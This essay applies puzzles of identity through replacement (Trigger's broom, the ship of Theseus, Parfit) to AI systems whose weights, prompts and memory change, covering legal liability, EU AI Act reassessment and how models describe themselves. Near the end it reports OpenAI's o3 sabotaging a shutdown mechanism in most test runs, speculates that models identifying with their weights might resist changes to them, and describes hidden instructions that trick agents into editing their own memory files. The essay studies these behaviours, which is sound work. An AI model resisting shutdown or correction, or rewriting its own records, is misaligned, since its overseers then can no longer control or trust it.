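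The switch differs from slow replacement in speed. If Dave survives the slow procedure but not the instant one, then either there is an exact rate at which he starts to die, or faster procedures produce a blend, perhaps 70 percent Dave and 30 percent somebody new. Wiley and Koene find both ideas absurd, since the finished brain is the same at any speed. They conclude that a person either survives both slow replacement and scan-and-copy or dies in both, and they argue for survival.

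Wiley and Koene's argument relies heavily on the finished brain being the same either way. But Trigger could end up with the same new head on the same new handle by two routes, and many people would call one a repair and the other a new broom, because they think a thing's history helps determine which thing it is. Wiley and Koene reply, in effect, that a mind is more like a book, which is the same book in every printed copy. Olson's objection to this view is that a person, unlike a pattern of words, can be awake in the morning and asleep at night.

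The line between gradual and sudden replacement can also be drawn less arbitrarily than Wiley and Koene allow. In a piecemeal replacement, however fast, some new neurons work alongside old ones for at least a moment, which never happens with a single switch. Chalmers thinks this is the best reply for someone who believes that Dave would survive only the gradual procedure, since the mixed brains in between may be what allow him to survive. But his survival would then depend on whether the surgeons threw one switch or two in quick succession, and that sort of answer is harder to accept about a person than about a broom because a life is at stake.

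The philosophy blog Conscious Entities defends continuity in another way, by comparing a person to one particular playing of a computer game. Someone who later reproduces every move has played a second, identical game. In gradual replacement the new neurons join a game in progress, whereas scan-and-copy stops the game and starts another, so the interruption matters, not the speed or the distance. But the blogger then considers someone who freezes in an accident, loses all brain activity and is later revived. It seems wrong to call the survivor a twin. The blogger suggests that having the same neurons may make up for the interruption.

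That suggestion suggests a rule that a person survives if either the activity or the matter carries over. The frozen patient keeps the matter, Dave keeps the activity, and the scanned patient keeps neither. The rule gives the answers that many people want, though it seems designed to. It also gives no clear answer if surgeons replace the frozen patient's neurons one by one before reviving her. Each replacement leaves nearly all of the matter in place, as with a ship, but she wakes with none of her old brain, after a complete stop in brain activity.

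Philosophers are divided about cases like these. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey in which 931 philosophers were asked about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter. Thirty-eight percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 percent that the traveller dies. Chalmers is inclined to be optimistic about instant uploading but would hesitate before trying it.

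### What Dave has to lose

For most purposes, Trigger needs only something that sweeps. If his broom did not survive its repairs, he has lost nothing he can use, and he and Sid could settle the matter by agreeing on what to call it. Dave can't settle his question that way, because he wants to know whether he will be there afterwards. It doesn't help him that someone else will do his job and be kind to his children. If he is going to die, agreeing to call his replacement Dave won't prevent it. Chalmers similarly suggests that the ship's identity may be partly a matter of words, and doubts how far its lessons apply to people.

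The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought the question about people was less deep than it feels. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he discussed a patient whose two brain hemispheres are put into separate bodies, where each works well and keeps much of the patient's mental life. The two resulting people cannot both be the patient, for the same reason that two brooms cannot both be the one Trigger started with. Neither has the better claim, so the patient is identical to neither. Yet if only one hemisphere had survived the operation, most people would say that the patient had lived, and it would be strange if the patient died because the other hemisphere survived too.

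Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is a relation he called R, roughly the continuity of memories, intentions and character, rather than identity. The patient has this relation to both of the later people. Parfit also thought that questions about identity in in-between cases could be "empty". On this view, someone who knows how many of Dave's neurons are silicon in month 50, and what he remembers and cares about, has nothing more to find out about whether he is really Dave. Similarly, Sid already has all the facts about the broom, though Dave may find this answer harder to accept.

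Olson tests Parfit's view by imagining kidnappers who scan Olson's brain without harming it and create a computer person with the same memories and character. They will torture either the computer person or the human one, and they let Olson choose which. If relation R were all that mattered, Olson should have no selfish preference. But Olson would much rather they tortured the computer person, and suspects that most people would feel the same. Olson is not very confident about this, and admits that our reactions to such cases may be mistaken.

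The kidnappers have left the original body intact, so there is an obvious person for Olson to worry about instead. Gradual replacement leaves Dave with nobody else to worry about. If the kidnappers told him before his first treatment that they would torture the man in his bed after one month, he would be terrified, and rightly. If they said 100 months, he would probably still be terrified, and it is hard to name a month after which he could stop worrying.

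## AI systems whose parts are replaced

Nobody can give Dave his treatment yet, but companies often replace the parts of AI systems and usually keep the name. The most important part is the *weights*, the numbers fixed by training that determine how an AI model responds. A company with a better model can switch to the new weights overnight and keep the old name. The *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins, is ordinary text that anyone with access can rewrite in a minute. Many systems also have a stored memory of earlier conversations, and tools such as a search engine or a calendar. The hardware changes most often. As Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026), a single conversation may move among many chips in data centres on several continents.

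In *Autoreflection* (2026), the philosopher Holly Lewis describes OpenClaw, software for running AI *agents*, which are models set up to carry out tasks by themselves. The parts of an OpenClaw agent are unusually easy to see. One file describes its character, another describes how it appears to the world, and a third holds a compressed history of what it has done. The agent loads its character file each time it starts up, and any language model can read the file. An owner could therefore replace the model and keep the agent's name, character and memories, or keep the model and empty the files.

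A broom has only physical parts to replace. People care least about the physical parts of an AI system, and hardly anyone would say that a chatbot had become a different one because a computer in another building produced its next sentence.

### An invented assistant

Suppose a chain of pharmacies runs an assistant called Fern, which answers customers' questions about medicines. In January, Fern runs on weights A and prompt 1, and has a file of notes about each customer. In March, the supplier replaces weights A with weights B. In June, the chain replaces prompt 1 with prompt 2. Like Chisholm's improvised table, Fern has changed one part at a time, until neither the original weights nor the original prompt is left.

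One customer told Fern in January that she was allergic to penicillin, and she needs Fern to keep taking that into account. The note is still in her file, so by her test Fern has survived. But how Fern uses the note depends on its weights and prompt. If Fern fails to connect her allergy with amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, after its weights are replaced, she is worse off than if Fern had lost the file and had to ask her again.

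The pharmacy needs Fern to do the same job at an acceptable cost, and Fern could do that even if every part of it were replaced. The pharmacy also has to answer for what Fern has already done. If Fern gave somebody bad advice in February, the pharmacy can't reasonably avoid responsibility in July by saying that the earlier Fern no longer exists.

A regulator needs to know whether the safety tests still apply. If the supplier tested weights B with prompt 1 before the March change, and the pharmacy had already tested prompt 2 with weights A, then every part has passed a test, but nobody has tested weights B with prompt 2, which is what customers now use. A broom head that fits a new handle will sweep much as it did on the old one, but a prompt that one model follows sensibly may lead another to refuse half the questions.

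### Who answers for it

Arbel and colleagues, who are lawyers and a philosopher, are mainly concerned with the pharmacy's second problem. They imagine a householder in 2030 who lets Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, improve a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on an OpenAI model, and sends out small, cheap agents built on Qwen, a Chinese model. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the home network has been using nearby connections, including a defence contractor's. The Qwen agents no longer exist. A particular build of Claude approved one of the routes, and nobody admits to running it.

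Arbel and colleagues think the law needs two kinds of identification. *Thin* identification ties each action to a human who can answer for it. *Thick* identification sorts the AIs themselves into lasting agents with coherent goals, so that the law can aim penalties at them. They want both because an owner who takes every reasonable care may still be unable to predict or watch everything an agent does. They argue that a penalty could work on an agent, conscious or not, as long as it pursues goals and adjusts when incentives change.

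A penalty has to reach the right agent. For Arbel and colleagues, how many agents the law should count depends on goals rather than bodies. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna is blamed for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't restrain Betty. If both are content when either gets what she wants, punishing one leaves the other free to carry on, and the law would do better to treat them as a single agent.

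AI agents are harder to count when their parts can be replaced. Arbel and colleagues describe an agent that starts as one version of Claude and then gets new weights, a modified system prompt and new conversations. They call this "the Theseus problem", after the ship of Theseus, and concede that appealing to psychological continuity does not settle how much an agent can change and still be the same agent.

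They propose counting "algorithmic corporations", or A-corps, instead. Humans would own an A-corp and AIs would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. The AI in charge would hold a cryptographic key and could issue limited permissions to other AIs, such as authority to spend up to $100. Anything an AI did with the A-corp's credentials would legally count as the A-corp's act. A bank would check the credentials and would not need to know whether the AI presenting them was the same one as yesterday. The A-corp would remain even if the weights, prompts and running copies all changed, as a company remains when all its staff have left. It would be the legal counterpart of "Trigger's broom" if that phrase is really a job title, held by one broom after another.

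If responsibility went with the weights, an owner facing a lawsuit could replace them and say that the culprit had gone. Under the proposal, the A-corp would still owe the money after its weights were replaced. Its owners would normally lose no more than their stake, but courts could make them pay more if the owners had given the A-corp too little capital or used it to hide a fraud. This limit would not protect anyone who ordered the wrongdoing.

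Arbel and colleagues also claim, more boldly, that A-corps would come to behave like single agents. AIs need money and computing power whatever their goals, so the ones running an A-corp would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and fail, and the survivors would respond sensibly to the threat of damages.

That might happen after years of competition, but a badly run A-corp can do its damage before it fails, and one with little money has little to lose. Replacement weakens the threat further. If an AI manager is due to be replaced next month by new weights with different goals, a fine next year gives it little reason to behave. Arbel and colleagues allow for making owners pay more if limited liability works badly.

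### When an update makes a new system

An A-corp would tell Fern's customer whom to sue. She might prefer to know beforehand whether July's Fern is as safe as the one that passed the tests, and the philosopher Andrea Ferrario makes that sort of question the basis of identity. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, holds that a system persists from one time to another if and only if three things are the same at both:

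- its technical function, such as predicting credit risk
- its *trustworthiness profile*, the list of commitments it has to meet, such as accuracy of at least 90 percent
- its *trustworthiness level*, a number that sums up how well it is meeting them.

In his simplest example, accuracy is the only commitment. The level is 1 when accuracy is at least 90 percent, 0.5 when it is between 70 and 90, and 0 below that. A system that slips from 96 percent to 91 is still the same system, but if it falls to 89, its level drops to 0.5 and it is no longer the same system. The definition does not mention parts, which puts it almost as far as possible from Chisholm's view. A company could replace every weight in a night, and the system would survive if its function, commitments and level stayed the same.

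Taken literally, the definition compares only two dates, which puts it in conflict with Ferrario's judgment of another of his examples. A bug lowers the level of a fitness app, and engineers replace the model. The level returns to what it was at launch, and the function and profile have not changed, so by the definition this is the app the company launched. Ferrario says instead that the app did not persist and that the marketing team may fairly sell it as new. He seems to rely on a further requirement, which he mentions only briefly, that a continuous path of functioning should connect the two dates.

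Ferrario also applies the criterion to two systems that exist at the same time. Two parcel-sorting machines in a warehouse run different models but do the same job, under the same commitments and at the same level. He counts them as identical sorting robots, but says this is hard to accept for the managers, who know how much the two differ in design and running costs. The managers have a point, because one machine could be destroyed while the other went on sorting parcels. Ferrario's criterion is closer to qualitative identity, restricted to the features that matter for the job. It would not settle Sid's question about the broom, but it may be all that a regulator needs.

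*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) applies the criterion to the European Union's AI Act. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight before selling it, and must monitor it afterwards. A "substantial modification" legally makes it a new system, which needs a new assessment. A change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

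In one of Ferrario's cases, a hospital emergency department uses an AI system to sort patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many older patients, who differ from the patients whose data the developers used. For about a month, the provider retrains the model overnight. The provider also adds fairness constraints to reduce disparities between age groups, and a feature that explains how a patient would have had to differ to get a different result. The hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy holds steady, and the provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree.

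On Ferrario's criterion, the clinicians are probably right. The system still has the same function, sorting patients into two groups, but its profile has changed because it has new commitments on fairness and explanation. Ferrario thinks the retraining probably reflects a fall in the level too. Unless the original commitments allowed for all these changes, the hospital has a new system, and if the changes affect compliance, the Act requires a new assessment.

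If the purpose is to decide when to test again, it makes sense to say that a system ceases to exist when it is made fairer, even though it can survive the replacement of all its weights. Nobody has yet checked whether the fairer system meets its new commitments.

The exception for planned changes is more worrying, because a provider that lists more possible changes in its first assessment can make more of them without creating a new system. Whether an updated system counts as the same one then depends partly on what the provider listed, much as the broom's survival may depend on Trigger's intentions. Ferrario expects some companies to exploit vague wording to avoid the cost of reassessment, and doubts that anyone could foresee every permissible change. He recommends standard reports and a combined score with a few broad bands, so that a drop into a lower band would raise an alarm but a small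 dip in one measure would not. However, a combined score could let better explanations make up for worse accuracy, which would seem unfair to a patient whom the system wrongly gave low priority.

### Copies

In the same example, the provider has sold licences for the triage system to twelve healthcare institutions. If it fails at one of them, somebody has to decide whether the others should stop using theirs. Ferrario finds no test in the Act for whether two stand-alone high-risk systems on the market at the same time are the same. Retraining can also make identical copies differ. Ferrario describes two hospitals that buy the same tool for finding small fractures in X-rays and install it on the same day. One retrains its copy often, on varied and carefully chosen data, and the other retrains less often on poorer data. After a while, a patient could get different answers from the two copies.

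An AI model can be copied, a complication that Trigger's broom doesn't raise. Hobbes's second ship was built from the old planks, so someone had to collect them, and it could not exist until they had been removed from the first ship. Copying a model leaves the original intact. The copy is identical to the original, and neither has the wear that would show which of two broom heads was older. Requiring that some part carry over at each change doesn't help to identify the original either, because everything carries over to every copy. A popular model has many *instances*, or running copies, at any moment, and people seldom ask which of them is the original.

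Arbel and colleagues add that anyone copying a system must choose what to include: the weights alone, the weights and the system prompt, or those two and the conversation so far. Rival candidates for the same identity can therefore keep different parts of the original. When Fern's supplier moved the pharmacy to weights B, it could have sold weights A to a competing chain, with a copy of prompt 1, as an assistant called Basil. Basil would answer questions just as Fern did in January, but Fern would have the customers' notes. The supplier could also put weights A back into Fern in August, unchanged by use, which Trigger could not do with his first broom head.

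The broom is a poor comparison for an AI assistant even when only one system has a claim to be the original. A new broom head sweeps much as the old one did, and the handle feels the same. New weights can change an assistant's knowledge, manner and mistakes all at once, because every reply depends on them. A user may recognise little besides the name, even though the prompt, memory and tools are still in place.

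### What the systems write about themselves

An AI system can also produce its own answer about what would count as its survival. *The Artificial Self* (2026) lists six things that a model's "I" might refer to: the weights, a character or persona, a single conversation, the model together with its tools and memory, a succession of related models, or all the copies running at once. Each could lead to different behaviour. A model that identified with its weights might try to stop engineers from changing them, while one that identified with its persona might try to get its conversations into the next model's training data. For a model that identified with the succession of related models, being replaced would be more like growing older than dying.

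*The Artificial Self* reports that telling a model to adopt one of these identities instead of another can change how it acts as much as giving it different goals. If so, a company could make a model less inclined to resist replacement by giving it a different description of itself. The paper also reports that a model's description of its own nature can shift with the assumptions of the person it is talking to, even when the conversation is about something else. A model's answer about whether it would survive an update is therefore poor evidence of whether it would. The company can change that answer by rewriting the system prompt, which is one of the replaceable parts.

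In a 2025 experiment cited by Arbel and colleagues, Palisade Research tested whether models would interfere with an attempt to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to allow "the machine", and not "yourself", to be shut down. When the prompt added that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again, models that already resisted did so more often, though this effect was smaller. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. Another possible explanation is that the added sentence makes the prompt more like the many stories in which a machine fights for its life, and a model trained on those stories might continue this one in the same way.

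Agents have also written about the ship to one another on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Lewis searched a record of the site's first twelve days and found the phrase "Ship of Theseus" in 258 posts and 600 comments. The record holds about 2.1 million items, so roughly one in 2,500 contained the phrase.

In a post titled "The Ship of Theseus Has an API" (an API is the interface that other programs use to access a piece of software), an agent called S1nth asked whether it would be the same S1nth after new code, a pruned memory and new core logic. It answered that the self is "the consistent execution of a function", which is close to Ferrario's answer. Another agent, eudaemon_0, had kept one identity file for four days but described itself as a new process "wearing a dead process's memories like a hand-me-down jacket". A third, void_watcher, posted an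 invented language with four words for "I": one for this session, one for a session among several running at once, one for the weights, and one for a self put together from a summary of an earlier one.

It is unclear how much of this the agents wrote unprompted. People could pose as agents on Moltbook, so Lewis looked closely at three agents that posted faster than any human could type. One of them, eudaemon_0, once posted two comments of more than 700 characters less than a millisecond apart. S1nth is not among the three, and fast posting shows only that a machine produced the text. An owner could still have told it what to write about. OpenClaw's template files also encourage agents to write about identity. One describes the agent as starting to work out who it is, and another currently includes the line "You're becoming someone." Lewis thinks the reflective tone comes more from these files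 than from the models' training, and reads the posts about the ship as attempts to solve practical problems of memory and security in philosophical language.

One of those problems doesn't arise for Trigger, who can tell Sid about the 17 heads because he was there when they were fitted and his memory is not part of the broom. An agent's record of its own changes is in its memory file, which the agent can edit, and an attacker can use hidden instructions to trick it into doing so. On Moltbook, an agent called Kindred_Stardust asked how it could know that the loyalty it felt had not come from such an attack, and suggested relying on its bond with its human owner. In reply, eudaemon_0 asked what would happen if the human forgot. A dated list of changes, kept where the agent cannot alter it, would be more reliable than the agent's record or the owner's memory.
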